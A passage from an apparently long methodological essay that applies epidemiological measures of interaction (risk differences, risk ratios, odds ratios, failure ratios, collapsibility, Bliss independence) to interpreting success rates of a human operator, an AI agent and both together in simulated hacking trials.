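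Rothman gave this idea a general form in 1976. In his model, a sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together guarantee the outcome, all of which are needed. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* repeats his example that drinking contaminated water causes cholera only if other factors are also present. Epidemiologists draw each sufficient cause as a pie and each condition as a slice. Two factors are synergistic in this sense if they are slices of the same pie. Researchers still build on this definition. *Evaluating synergistic effects among multiple factors in disease causation*, for example, extends an index of synergy to more than two factors.

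A cause therefore has no fixed strength. Rothman and Greenland (2005) explain in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* that the strength of a cause depends on how common the other slices of its pies are. In the main example, the operator's 25 points depend partly on the targets. The same operator would add fewer points on a set of machines that mostly lacked the weaknesses he or she knows how to exploit.

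### Sorting targets by type

In a hacking trial, the model sorts targets by what would happen to each one in each condition. A target either is breached or stays secure under the scanner, the operator, the agent and the team, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible patterns. If adding the operator or the agent never prevents a breach that would otherwise have happened, only six of these patterns remain.

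| Target type | Scanner | Operator | Agent | Team | Team − operator − agent + scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | Secure | Secure | Secure | Secure | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Open | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 |
| Needs the operator | Secure | Falls | Secure | Falls | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Needs the agent | Secure | Secure | Falls | Falls | 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
| Substitutable | Secure | Falls | Falls | Falls | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
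| Team-only | Secure | Secure | Secure | Falls | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 |

The last column gives each target a contrast of its own, scoring 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. A success rate is the average of these scores, so the contrast for the whole trial is the average of the targets' contrasts. Four types contribute nothing. Each team-only target adds 1 and each substitutable target, which either attacker could compromise alone, takes 1 away. Hence

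interaction contrast = share of team-only targets − share of substitutable targets

No such equation holds for the ratio of risk ratios, which is the main theoretical reason to prefer differences. In the main example, the ratio is 0.31, a strongly negative interaction, but the 10-point contrast means that at least 10% of the targets were breached only by the team.

The share could be larger, because the four success rates do not determine all six shares. The scanner's 5% success rate is the share of open targets, and the team's 25% failure rate is the share of resistant ones. The operator's extra 25 points over the scanner include both targets that need the operator and substitutable targets, in unknown proportions. The two columns below show the extremes, and both produce the example's rates of 5%, 30%, 40% and 75%.

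| Target type | Fewest team-only targets | Most team-only targets |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 25% | 25% |
| Open | 5% | 5% |
| Needs the operator | 25% | 0% |
| Needs the agent | 35% | 10% |
| Substitutable | 0% | 25% |
| Team-only | 10% | 35% |

### When an attacker can get in the way

The assumption that neither factor ever hurts must hold for every target, and data cannot confirm it. VanderWeele and Knol find it plausible for smoking and lung cancer, since nobody supposes that smoking protects anyone from the disease. They find it implausible for alcohol and stroke, because alcohol may prevent strokes in some people and cause them in others. Hacking seems more like the alcohol case, because an agent may set off an alarm that a patient operator would have avoided, and an operator may stop an agent that was about to succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues give another reason to doubt the assumption,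 since they found that human-AI combinations perform worse on average than the better of the two alone.

If adding an operator or agent sometimes prevents a compromise, a positive contrast no longer proves that team-only targets exist. Consider a machine that the scanner compromises but that locks itself whenever an operator or agent attacks it. Its contrast is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1, the same as a team-only target's, although the team fails to compromise it. Only targets that the scanner compromises can mislead in this way, so dropping the scanner's rate from the contrast fixes the problem and leaves p11 − p10 − p01.

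The shorter formula subtracts the operator's and the agent's scores from the team's. The result is 1 in any of the 16 patterns where the target falls to the team but to neither member alone. In every other pattern it is 0 or less, because the team fails or at least one member also succeeds alone. The average over all targets therefore cannot exceed the share that falls to the team but to neither member alone. In the example, the average is 75 − 30 − 40 = 5 percentage points, so at least 5% of targets are of this kind, even if the operator or the agent sometimes hurts.

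That 5% might include targets that fall to the scanner and to the team but to neither member alone. Ruling these out requires subtracting the scanner's rate as well, and 75 − 30 − 40 − 5 = 0, so in the example this stricter test doesn't show that any target falls only to the team. VanderWeele and Knol note that the 5% is enough if one of the two factors never hurts. If the operator never hurts, any target that falls to the scanner also falls to the operator alone, so there are no such targets to rule out.

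A trial in which "neither" means no attack avoids the difficulty. Because p00 is then zero, all three formulas give the same number, and a positive contrast proves, without any assumption about harm, that team-only targets exist.

The lower bound is often uninformative. VanderWeele and Robins (2006) stress in *Biologic Interaction and Their Identification* that conditions of this kind are sufficient but not necessary, so the interaction may exist even when the test fails. Once the operator's and the agent's rates add up to 100% or more, p11 − p10 − p01 cannot be positive, however many team-only targets there are. In the earlier example with easy targets, where the rates were 40%, 70%, 70% and 95%, the difference is −45 points. Even if adding the operator or the agent never turns a success into a failure, the team-only share in that example could be anything from 0% to 25%. Chance adds to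 the problem, because with 100 separate targets in each condition, the standard error of p11 − p10 − p01 in the main example is about 8 points, so a trial of that size could not distinguish 5% from zero.

### What a zero contrast can hide

Because substitutable targets cancel team-only ones, a contrast of zero does not mean that the operator and the agent act independently. Pearce and Greenland show this with an example of two people, recast here as two machines. The operator and the agent can compromise the first machine either alone or together, but they can compromise the second only together. The operator and the agent each have a success rate of 50%, and the team's is 100%. If the scanner compromises neither machine, the contrast is 100 − 50 − 50 + 0 = 0, even though the second machine is a team-only target. A pair in which one machine needs the operator and the other needs the agent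 produces the same four rates with no team-only target.

More data would not distinguish these pairs. Miettinen concluded that researchers cannot infer independence, even from very large samples, unless they know how much the people susceptible to one factor overlap with those susceptible to the other. In a hacking trial, this means knowing whether operators and agents tend to break into the same machines.

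A laboratory can restore a test machine to its original state and attack it again in another condition, using an operator who has not seen it before. Doctors cannot do this with patients. Running all four conditions several times on each machine would show directly which machines the team reliably breaks into but either member alone seldom does.

A contrast of zero also raises a question of definition, because a substitutable target may not involve any interaction. Miettinen defined synergism as the existence of cases in which the effect requires both factors, and antagonism as one factor's ability to block the other's effect. On a natural reading, a machine that either attacker could compromise alone fits neither definition. Greenland and Poole (1988) objected in *Invariants and noninvariants in the concept of interdependent effects* that the classification under Miettinen's definitions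 depends on which condition serves as the reference.

Substitutable targets, which either the operator or the agent can compromise alone, show the difficulty. An attacker who starts with the scanner needs to add only one of them to compromise such a machine, but a defender who starts with the full team must remove both to save it. By Miettinen's definition the two removals are synergistic, although nothing about the machine has changed. Greenland and Poole solve this by counting substitutable cases as a form of interference, in which whichever cause acts first leaves nothing for the other to do. Independence then implies additive risk differences. Without this convention, the operator and agent could be independent and still fall short of the additive benchmark because they can compromise the same machines. The additive benchmark of 65% is thus the right prediction for "no interaction" only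 if overlap between operator and agent counts as interaction.

Sorting targets by type also assumes that each target has a fixed outcome in each condition. Real attacks involve luck, and an agent may compromise a machine on one attempt and fail on the next. Greenland and Poole treat such cases with hazards, the rates at which targets that are still secure fall at a given moment. Under independence, the effects on the hazard then add up, rather than the effects on the success rate. If all the example's targets were alike, adding the hazards would be the same as multiplying failure ratios, and the benchmark would be 56% instead of 65%. This weakens part of the theoretical support for adding success rates when success is common, as it is likely to be in hacking trials.

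### Mechanisms that rates cannot identify

Siemiatycki and Thomas (1981) and Thompson (1991) broadened Saracci's doubt about biology. They argued that different biological mechanisms can produce the same rates, so one cannot infer the mechanism from the rates. VanderWeele and Knol work through an example like Siemiatycki and Thomas's, in which a disease develops only if two separate stages both occur. Each stage has a 1% chance. One factor raises the chance of the first stage to 2%, and another raises the chance of the second stage to 5%. Neither factor affects the other's stage.

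The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither factor, 0.02% with the first, 0.05% with the second and 0.10% with both. The ratio of risk ratios is 1. The interaction contrast is +0.04 percentage points, and even the strictest formula, which subtracts the other three risks from the joint one, gives +0.02 percentage points. At least 2 people in 10,000 would therefore get the disease if exposed to both factors but not otherwise. The factors still do not interact physically, because each acts on a different stage.

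As a rule of thumb, Thompson suggested that the effects of factors that do not interact biologically should multiply if a disease needs several stages and the factors act on different ones, and should add if a single harmful event is enough. VanderWeele and Knol accept that such rules may be of some use but warn against using them to infer the mechanism from the observed rates. Additive rates could come from a single-event disease without interaction or from a multi-stage disease in which the factors hinder each other. Multiplicative rates could come from independent stages or from a single-event disease with a real biological interaction.

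The objection does not affect the practical argument. The city prevents more cancers by starting with smokers' homes whether asbestos and smoke act together in the lung or decades apart. A weaker version of the causal argument also holds. Pearce and Greenland imagine someone who smokes from 18 to 20, works with asbestos from 45 to 65 and then develops lung cancer. The two exposures were never in the body at the same time, but if the cancer would not have occurred without both, the effect of one depended on the other. They call this causal interdependence and regard it as a proper subject for epidemiology, even though it does not identify the mechanism. Several authors have proposed that it no longer be called "biological interaction", and VanderWeele and Knol suggest "sufficient cause interaction" instead.

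The older usage persists in Thompson and Zhao, who adopt VanderWeele and Knol's definition of biological interaction as two exposures physically interacting and recommend assessing it by departures from additivity. VanderWeele and Knol reject that step because they hold that tests on rates cannot in general detect physical interaction. The STROBE passage that Thompson and Zhao quote in support is about public health and clinical decisions and does not settle the biological question.

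In a hacking trial, the equivalent mistake would be to treat a positive contrast as evidence that the operator and the agent exchanged ideas or corrected each other's errors. The same contrast could arise if they handled different parts of each attack and neither improved the other's work. Telling these explanations apart requires records of what each did during the attacks.

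## The case for measuring interaction in ratios

Differences are useful for counting how many more machines an attacker compromises, but supporters of ratios care more about prediction. A laboratory tests an agent on its own machines partly to learn how the agent would perform on other targets that are easier or harder to break into. If the agent's effect is the same at every starting rate, an evaluator can measure it once and apply it to those targets. Epidemiologists call such an effect stable, or portable.

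The no-interaction benchmarks are predictions of this kind. In the main example, the agent raises the scanner's success rate by 35 points, and adding those points to the operator's 30% gives the additive benchmark of 65%. Applying the agent's odds ratio of 12.7 to the same 30% gives the odds benchmark of 84%. An interaction means that the prediction failed, and a failure is more informative on a scale where such predictions usually succeed. For this reason, VanderWeele and Knol suggest that an interaction on a ratio scale could matter more than one on the difference scale, provided that ratios do vary less.

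### Predictions that stay between 0% and 100%

In the example, the agent raises the share of targets compromised from the scanner's 5% to 40%. The table below applies the same agent to three other sets of targets, where the scanner compromises 2%, 20% and 80%.

| Scale | Agent's effect | Predicted rate from 2% | Predicted rate from 20% | Predicted rate from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | +35 points | 37% | 55% | 115% |
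| Risk ratio | 8 | 16% | 160% | 640% |
| Odds ratio | 12.7 | 21% | 76% | 98% |
| Failure ratio | 0.63 | 38% | 49% | 87% |

Differences and risk ratios both predict impossible success rates for the easiest targets. An odds ratio never does, as Jansen, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?*, point out, because any positive odds correspond to a probability between 0 and 1. (The failure ratio is also safe as long as the agent helps.) Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, give the formula for the odds-ratio row:

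predicted rate = odds ratio × starting rate / (1 + starting rate × (odds ratio − 1))

Logistic regression works with odds, so its predicted probabilities always stay between 0 and 1. VanderWeele and Knol note that models built on differences or risk ratios can predict values outside that range, and that software often fails to fit these models once they include other variables.

A high starting rate also limits how large the difference and the risk ratio can be. At a starting rate of 50%, the difference can't exceed 50 points and the risk ratio can't exceed 2, but the odds ratio can take any positive value (Wang 2022, *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*). Two groups of targets may therefore be unable to have the same difference. In an example that Wang cites, a treatment raises one group's rate from 27% to 46%. A group that starts above 81% can't rise by the same 19 points,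 so the effect must differ between the groups on the difference scale.

Another advantage of the odds ratio over the risk ratio is that it gives the same answer whether one counts successes or failures, because, as Shannin and Brumback observe, the odds ratio for one outcome is the reciprocal of the odds ratio for its opposite. In the main example, the ratio of odds ratios is 0.55 for successes and 1.8 for failures, and both mean that the team succeeds less often than multiplying the separate odds ratios would predict. With risk ratios, counting failures instead of successes reverses the interaction. Differences have the same symmetry, so this is an argument only against risk ratios.

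VanderWeele and Knol also recount an older argument that risk ratios are better than risk differences for judging causation. In 1959 Cornfield and colleagues compared the links between smoking and several diseases. Measured as a ratio, the link was strong for lung cancer but not for the other diseases. Measured as a difference, it was similar for all of them. Epidemiologists treated specificity, a strong link with one disease in particular, as a sign of causation, so the ratio seemed more useful. VanderWeele and Knol reply that the more useful measure varies by setting. The argument matters little in a hacking trial that randomises its conditions, because randomisation already supports a causal interpretation.

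### Evidence from medical trials

In practice, a risk ratio can stay the same across groups with different baseline risks. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) uses data on drugs that prevent strokes by lowering blood pressure. Without treatment, about 1.5% of patients with mildly raised blood pressure had a stroke within five years, compared with 20% of those with moderately raised pressure. Treatment multiplied the risk by 0.6 in both groups. This reduced the risk by 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second, with an average of 4.5. A doctor who subtracted that average from the 1.5% risk of a patient with mildly raised pressure would predict a negative risk.

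Evidence from one treatment is weak, so researchers have surveyed meta-analyses, each of which combines several trials of the same treatment. Trial results are heterogeneous when they differ by more than chance would explain. If results are less heterogeneous on one scale, effects on that scale are more likely to be stable.

Engels, Schmid and colleagues (2000), in *Heterogeneity and statistical significance in meta-analysis*, analysed 125 meta-analyses using both risk differences and odds ratios. VanderWeele and Knol report that the evidence of heterogeneity was stronger (a lower p-value) for differences in 107 of the 125, and that at a cutoff of 0.10, 59 (47%) were heterogeneous on differences and 44 (35%) on odds ratios. Sterne and Egger (2001) found a smaller gap among 78 meta-analyses. At a cutoff of 0.05, 35% were heterogeneous on differences, 29% on odds ratios and 27% on risk ratios.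 Deeks and Altman (2003) examined 1,889 meta-analyses and also found more heterogeneity on differences than on either ratio.

In the 2000 survey, the choice of scale seldom changed the conclusion about a treatment. The two measures agreed on statistical significance in most meta-analyses, and no meta-analysis showed significant benefit on one measure and significant harm on the other.

A conference abstract of a 2015 paper by Shrier, Poole and VanderWeele, *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*, offers another explanation for the pattern. A test for heterogeneity may have more statistical power on one scale than on another, so that it detects a real difference between trials more often. The abstract describes two simulated populations with 75 people in each treatment group. In the first, the chance of the outcome was 20.6% with or without treatment, and in the second,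 treatment raised it from 27% to 46%. The effects differ on every scale, since only the second is nonzero. But the test would detect the difference 47% of the time with risk differences and 35% of the time with odds ratios, the same percentages as in the 2000 survey. With other inputs, the test has more power with odds ratios. Shrier and colleagues conclude that the surveys do not justify avoiding any of the three measures.

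In a later and much larger survey, *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022) estimated the amount of heterogeneity as well as testing for it. They reanalysed 64,929 meta-analyses from Cochrane, a library of medical reviews, and mainly used I², the percentage of variation between trials that chance does not explain. I² was noticeably higher for differences than for ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses and noticeably lower in 10 to 15%.

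I² is still partly open to the objection about power, because statisticians usually compute it from the same test statistic, and it grows with the size of the trials. The survey also used a measure that divides the spread of the true effects by their average. This measure doesn't grow with trial size, but it becomes unstable when the average effect is near zero. Like I², it was generally higher for differences. The survey presents these findings only as supporting evidence. The surveys make it fairly likely that ratios vary less than differences across medical trials, but they don't clearly favour odds ratios over risk ratios. Whether the same is true of AI agents attacking computers would have to be tested separately.

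### Theoretical grounds for stability

Schmidt, Dudbridge and Groenwold (2016) accepted the point about power but replied that there are also theoretical reasons to expect odds ratios to vary less. Ding and VanderWeele give one in *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015). Suppose that the success rates in three of the four conditions are random numbers between 0 and 1. The additive benchmark for the fourth condition then falls between 0 and 1, as a success rate must, in two cases out of three. The risk-ratio benchmark does so in three cases out of four, and the odds benchmark always does. More combinations of success rates therefore show no interaction on the odds-ratio scale than on the other two.

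Wang objects that the result depends on what one assumes to be random. Real success rates need not follow the distribution that is convenient for the calculation, and under a different starting assumption the risk ratio does better than the odds ratio. The objection seems right, because the calculation shows only which combinations of rates are possible on each scale, not which ones occur. Even if a constant odds ratio is possible in every trial, the actual odds ratio could still vary from one trial to the next.

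### Whether odds ratios are portable

Doi and colleagues went further than most supporters of ratios and called on clinical researchers to stop using the risk ratio. They imagined a study in which 77% of people with lung cancer smoked at least ten cigarettes a day, compared with 58% of people without it. The odds ratio is 2.4 however common the disease is, but the risk ratio is about 2.2 if a tenth of the population has the disease and only 1.1 if nine-tenths have it. They concluded that the risk ratio reflects how common the outcome is as well as how strong the effect is. In 140,620 trials from Cochrane, they found no association between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was, while the risk ratio moved towards 1 as the outcome became more common. They proposed that researchers analyse trials with odds ratios, then convert the results into risks with the formula given earlier.

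Xiao, Chen and colleagues disputed the assumption that odds ratios are portable in *Is the Odds Ratio "portable" in meta-analysis?*. In a second response, *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021) called Doi and colleagues' reasoning circular because they assume a model with a constant odds ratio and then show that the odds ratio is constant in it. One could as easily assume a constant risk ratio of 2. The odds ratio would then be 2.1 for a treatment that raises a risk from 5% to 10% and 6 for one that raises a risk from 40% to 80%.

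The 140,620 trials don't show that any one treatment has the same odds ratio in different populations, because they tested many different treatments and the analysis ignored which meta-analysis each trial came from. Xiao and colleagues instead examined how both ratios varied with the starting risk within 20,198 meta-analyses. How portable each ratio was differed between settings, and neither was portable everywhere. Xiao and colleagues recommend that researchers report how an effect changes with the starting risk.

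In *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022), Doi's group used its opponents' own examples to defend its proposal and maintained that the odds ratio does not depend on baseline risk. Xiao and colleagues have the stronger case on the general claim, because a formula cannot guarantee that an effect stays constant in practice. The narrower point about impossible predictions still holds.

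The dispute matters little when an outcome is rare, because the two ratios are then nearly equal. *Distributional interaction* finds that, when two factors interact but have no separate effects, the gap between the two scales becomes noticeable as the starting risk approaches 10%. Success rates in a hacking trial can easily exceed that.

More recent work examines what must stay constant when researchers apply a trial's results to another population. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) covers more than a dozen effect measures and distinguishes between assuming that similar people have the same average outcomes in both populations and assuming only that the effect is the same. *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures* (2026) compares these two kinds of assumption by applying the results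 of a lung cancer screening trial to the population of a national health survey. Assuming the same outcomes underestimated the six-year risk of death by about 7%. Carrying over only the risk ratio avoided this problem because the method started from the survey population's own risk. The estimated risk ratio was nearly the same under both assumptions, so the choice mattered mainly for absolute risks.

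A laboratory could follow the second approach by running the scanner on a sample of new targets and applying the agent's ratio to the scanner's success rate there. This takes less work than repeating the whole trial, but the ratio must be stable across the two sets of targets. Jansen and colleagues add that researchers still need to understand what makes outcomes differ, whichever measure they choose. The choice only determines how much of the variation appears in the starting risk and how much in the effect.

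### Counting successes or failures

In 1958 the biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed choosing a ratio by asking whom an intervention can affect. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), by Anders Huitfeldt and colleagues, revives the idea. An intervention that lowers the risk of an event can help only people who would otherwise have had the event, so researchers should compare the proportions who have it. An intervention that raises the risk can affect only people who would otherwise have avoided the event, so researchers should compare the proportions who avoid it.

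Colnet and colleagues illustrate the second case with Russian roulette, an example they take from Huitfeldt. A player has a one-in-six chance of being shot and may also die of something else during the study. Suppose that 10% of a healthy group would die anyway. Playing raises the figure to 25%, because the game kills a sixth of the other 90%. In a very sick group where 70% would die anyway, playing raises it to 75%. The risk difference is 15 points in the healthy group but 5 in the sick group, the risk ratio is 2.5 but 1.07, and the odds ratio is 3 but 1.3. Only the survival ratio is the same in both groups, at 5/6, which reflects that the game is equally dangerous for everyone.

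Under Sheps's rule, the failure ratio suits intrusion trials better, because an agent can add a success only where the attack would otherwise have failed. If the agent in the main example never turns a success into a failure, its failure ratio of 0.63 means it compromises 37% of the targets on which the scanner fails. The example has a positive interaction on this scale but a negative one on the risk ratio and odds ratio scales. An evaluator who prefers ratios because they are stable must still choose which ratio to use, and that choice can reverse the sign of the interaction. For a defensive tool that prevents compromises, the ordinary risk ratio would be the better choice under the same rule.

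The rule works only under certain conditions, which *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022) explains with a model where hidden traits act as switches that determine who responds to a treatment. Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2016), in *The Choice of Effect Measure for Binary Outcomes*, had earlier defined effects directly as the proportion of people whose outcome a treatment would switch. The matching ratio is stable if one type of switch explains every response and having the switch is unrelated to the starting risk.

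Both conditions are doubtful for hacking. A machine that resists the scanner is probably better defended than average, and the same defences may stop the agent. Among the machines the scanner fails to compromise, the agent would then compromise a smaller share of the well-defended ones than of the poorly defended ones. The agent may also turn some successes into failures, which would offset some of the failures it turns into successes.

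Time limits are another source of instability. *Towards the Revival of Survival Ratio* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) develops methods for modelling ratios of survival and of failure over time. In a prostate cancer trial, the estimated survival ratio for a dose of oestrogen rose during follow-up. In a breast cancer screening trial, the ratio of cumulative risks crossed 1, so the direction of the comparison depended on the length of follow-up. By analogy, an agent's failure ratio after one hour of attack may not hold after ten.

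### Why a pooled odds ratio can mislead

Targets in a trial usually vary in difficulty, and pooling them can change the odds ratio even when it is the same for each kind of target. Suppose that an agent raises success from 50% to 90% on easy targets and from 10% to 50% on hard ones. The odds ratio is 9 in both groups. In a trial with equal numbers of each, success rises from 30% to 70%, and the odds ratio is about 5.4.

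| Targets | Scanner | Agent | Difference | Risk ratio | Failure ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 90% | +40 points | 1.8 | 0.20 | 9 |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | +40 points | 5 | 0.56 | 9 |
| Equal mix | 30% | 70% | +40 points | 2.3 | 0.43 | 5.4 |

The pooled odds ratio is 5.4, although no group has an odds ratio below 9. This happens even though the randomisation is sound, because the odds ratio is not collapsible. Colnet and colleagues call a measure collapsible if its pooled value is always a weighted average of its values within the groups, and no weighted average of values of 9 or more can equal 5.4. The difference is collapsible, with each group weighted by its share of the targets. The risk ratio is collapsible too, but its weights depend on the starting rates. Easy targets supply five-sixths of the scanner's successes, so the pooled risk ratio is 5/6 × 1.8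 + 1/6 × 5 = 2.3.

*Rothman diagrams* (2025) explains the reason geometrically. Each group is a point on a graph, with the scanner's success rate on the horizontal axis and the agent's on the vertical axis. Points with the same difference lie on a straight line, as do points with the same risk ratio, but points with the same odds ratio (other than 1) lie on a curve. Pooling two groups of equal size gives the midpoint between their points, which is on the same straight line but not on the same curve. Here the midpoint is 30% for the scanner and 70% for the agent. With the scanner at 30%, the agent would have to reach 79% for the odds ratio to be 9.

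A pooled odds ratio is therefore a poor guide to other mixes of targets. An evaluator who applied the pooled 5.4 to hard targets alone would predict a rise from 10% to 38%, but the agent reaches 50%. *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026) finds the same contrast in simulations. Pooled odds ratios changed with the population even when the treatment's odds ratio was the same for everyone, whereas pooled risk ratios stayed constant if everyone had the same risk ratio.

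The distortion is often modest. In a hypothetical example from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Campbell and Jansen, 2026), a treatment multiplies the odds of lung disease by 0.61 both for smokers, who have a starting risk of 50%, and for non-smokers, who have a starting risk of 12%. The pooled odds ratio in an equal mix of the two groups is 0.65. Campbell and Jansen suspect that the bias in meta-analyses is usually small compared with sampling error, but they advise checking for it when starting risks vary by more than one or two units on the log-odds scale. The easy and hard targets above differ by 2.2 units, and a trial that includes both nearly open and well-defended machines could have a wider range.

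Pooling can also create an interaction that exists in neither group. In the next table, the operator and the agent each multiply the scanner's odds of success by 9, and the team multiplies them by 81, on both hard and easy targets. (The scanner's rate on hard targets is exactly 1 in 82.)

| Targets | Scanner | Operator | Agent | Team | Ratio of odds ratios | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
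| Hard | 1.2% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 1 | +31.2 points |
| Easy | 10% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| Equal mix | 5.6% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 0.76 | +15.6 points |

An evaluator with only the pooled rates would report a negative interaction on the odds scale. The ratio of odds ratios also depends on the mix of targets. It would be 0.85 if hard targets made up a tenth of the trial and 0.95 if they made up nine-tenths. Laboratories using the same operators and agent could therefore report different interactions only because they chose different targets.

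The pooled contrast of 15.6 points is the plain average of 31.2 and 0. It doesn't show that all the additive interaction occurs on hard targets, but it must be zero when the contrast is zero in both groups. The pooled ratio of risk ratios can differ from 1 even when it equals 1 in both groups, although the risk ratio itself is collapsible. Suppose the scanner compromises 10% of targets in each of two equal groups, the operator doubles that rate only in the first group, and the agent doubles it only in the second. If the team reaches 20% in both, neither group has any interaction on risk ratios. The pooled rates for the scanner, operator, agent and team are 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%, which give a ratio of risk ratios of 0.89.

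Defenders of the odds ratio do not regard this behaviour as a flaw. Doi's group argues that a pooled odds ratio should differ from the odds ratios within groups whenever the groups have different risks, and that the gap is not a bias. The odds ratio within a group describes targets of a given difficulty, while the pooled odds ratio describes the whole collection. Predicting results on new targets requires the odds ratio within each group, so the evaluator has to record how difficult the targets are and either analyse easy and hard ones separately or include difficulty in the model.

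Jansen and colleagues point out that this remedy is limited because an odds ratio accounts only for the variables in the analysis and averages over everything else. The machines in a "hard" group may differ in ways that nobody recorded, and a finer grouping could change the odds ratio again. A group's risk ratio or risk difference does not change merely because its machines have different starting risks, as long as the effect is the same for all of them.

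Colnet and colleagues consider the difference the easiest measure to apply to a new population, because researchers need to adjust only for characteristics that change the effect. The other measures generally also require adjusting for characteristics that change the starting risk. This advantage depends on the effect adding the same number of points at different starting rates. Russian roulette does not meet this condition. Neither does an agent that adds 40 points on hard targets, because it can add at most 20 on machines that are already compromised 80% of the time.

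## How the way an attack combines skills sets the expected team result

The right benchmark for a team also depends on how the attack works. An operator and an agent may handle different parts of one attack, attack separately by different routes, or pool their skill on the same problem. If neither changes how well the other performs, the team's expected success rate differs across these three cases, and each rate is the no-interaction benchmark of a different scale.

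### Successive stages

Suppose an attack has an entry stage (getting into a network) and a takeover stage (gaining control of one machine on it). The attack fails unless both stages succeed. The operator improves only the entry stage, and the agent improves only the takeover stage.

| Condition | Entry | Takeover, once inside | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (scanner) | 20% | 25% | 5% |
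| Operator only | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Agent only | 20% | 75% | 15% |
| Both | 60% | 75% | 45% |

The operator and the agent each triple the scanner's success rate from 5% to 15%, and the team's rate is 45%, nine times the scanner's. Risk ratios therefore show no interaction, since 3 × 3 = 9, as with the two-stage disease in VanderWeele and Knol's example. But the interaction contrast is 45 − 15 − 15 + 5 = +20 points and the ratio of odds ratios is 1.38, although neither party affects the other's stage of the attack. The agent adds 10 points to the scanner's rate and 30 to the operator's because three times as many of the operator's attacks reach the stage where the agent helps.

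The targets don't have to be alike for the two effects to multiply. If the operator triples the chance of entry on every target and the agent triples the chance of takeover, together they raise the overall success rate ninefold, even when machines that are hard to enter are also hard to take over. This fails for easy targets, because a chance above one third cannot triple.

Some risk models of cyberattacks have a similar structure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* divides attacks into the tactics they require, as listed in the public catalogue MITRE ATT&CK, and estimates how AI changes the chance of success at each. Its estimates suggest that AI helps more with three tactics than with the other eleven, although the amount of help varies a good deal. If an operator's strengths were mainly in the other eleven, risk ratios would be the natural benchmark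 for the operator and AI together.

The main example, with rates of 5%, 30%, 40% and 75%, cannot come from a chain like this if all targets have the same chances. The operator's success rate is 6 times the scanner's, and the agent's is 8 times the scanner's. Because no chance can exceed 100%, the scanner's chances at the two stages could be at most 1/6 and 1/8, for an overall rate of at most 2.1%, but its actual rate is 5%. The risk-ratio benchmark reaches an impossible 240% for the same reason.

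### Alternative routes

Now suppose the operator and the agent attack each target separately, and the team succeeds if either does. The operator succeeds on 30% of targets and the agent on 40%, independently of each other. In the "neither" condition there is no attack, so p00 is zero. The team fails only when both fail, which happens on 70% × 60% = 42% of targets, so it succeeds on 58%.

Failure rates multiply exactly here (70% × 60% = 42%), so the failure ratio shows no interaction. The contrast in success rates is 58 − 30 − 40 + 0 = −12 points. Those 12 points are the substitutable targets, which each attacker could breach alone (30% × 40%). Adding the two solo rates counts these targets twice, so the negative contrast does not indicate interference.

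Pharmacologists call this benchmark Bliss independence, after C. I. Bliss, who classified the joint action of poisons in 1939. Roell, Reif and Motsinger-Reif (2017), in *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy*, describe his example of an organism that dies from two poisons, which perhaps attack different vital systems. If A and B are the shares that each poison kills alone, then

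share killed by both = A + B − A × B

With 0.30 and 0.40 this gives 0.58 again.

Some organisms die without any poison, just as the scanner alone compromises some targets. In *Statistical determination of synergy based on Bliss definition of drugs independence*, Demidenko and Miller (2019) account for these deaths by dividing each survival rate by the control group's before multiplying the results together. The same calculation with the main example's failure rates gives the failure-ratio benchmark of 56%.

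Bliss independence can also describe successive stages. *Mathematical modeling of multi-drugs therapy* applies it to antiviral drugs that block different stages of a virus's replication. Drugs that stop 50% and 60% of viruses on their own stop 80% together, because a virus must get past both, and the doctor needs only one of them to work. Similarly, one successful attacker is enough to compromise a machine, so the machine must withstand both to stay secure. In each case, success rates multiply for the side that must succeed every time, which is the virus in the first example and the machine in the second.

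Independence is a strong assumption, because a target that is hard for an operator is often hard for an agent too. Suppose half the targets are easy and half are hard, and the operator's and agent's results are independent within each group.

| Targets | Operator | Agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Hard | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Equal mix | 30% | 40% | 54% |

As with odds ratios, pooling the two kinds of target creates an interaction that neither kind shows separately. An evaluator who had only the bottom row would expect 58% but see 54%.

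Bliss's formula allowed for this. As *Drug Combinations* gives it, with A the stronger agent's effect and r the correlation between susceptibility to the two,

combined effect = A + B × (1 − A) × (1 − r)

With r = 0 the team reaches 58%. With r = 1 it reaches only the agent's 40%, because the operator compromises nothing the agent would have missed. If the two never compromise the same machine, the team reaches 70%, which is the additive benchmark. Two attackers who have no influence on each other could therefore have any combined success rate from 40% to 70%. *Modeling combination therapies in patient cohorts and cell cultures* (Arun, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a baseline that includes correlation to separate possibly synergistic drug combinations from those that the drugs' separate effects can explain.

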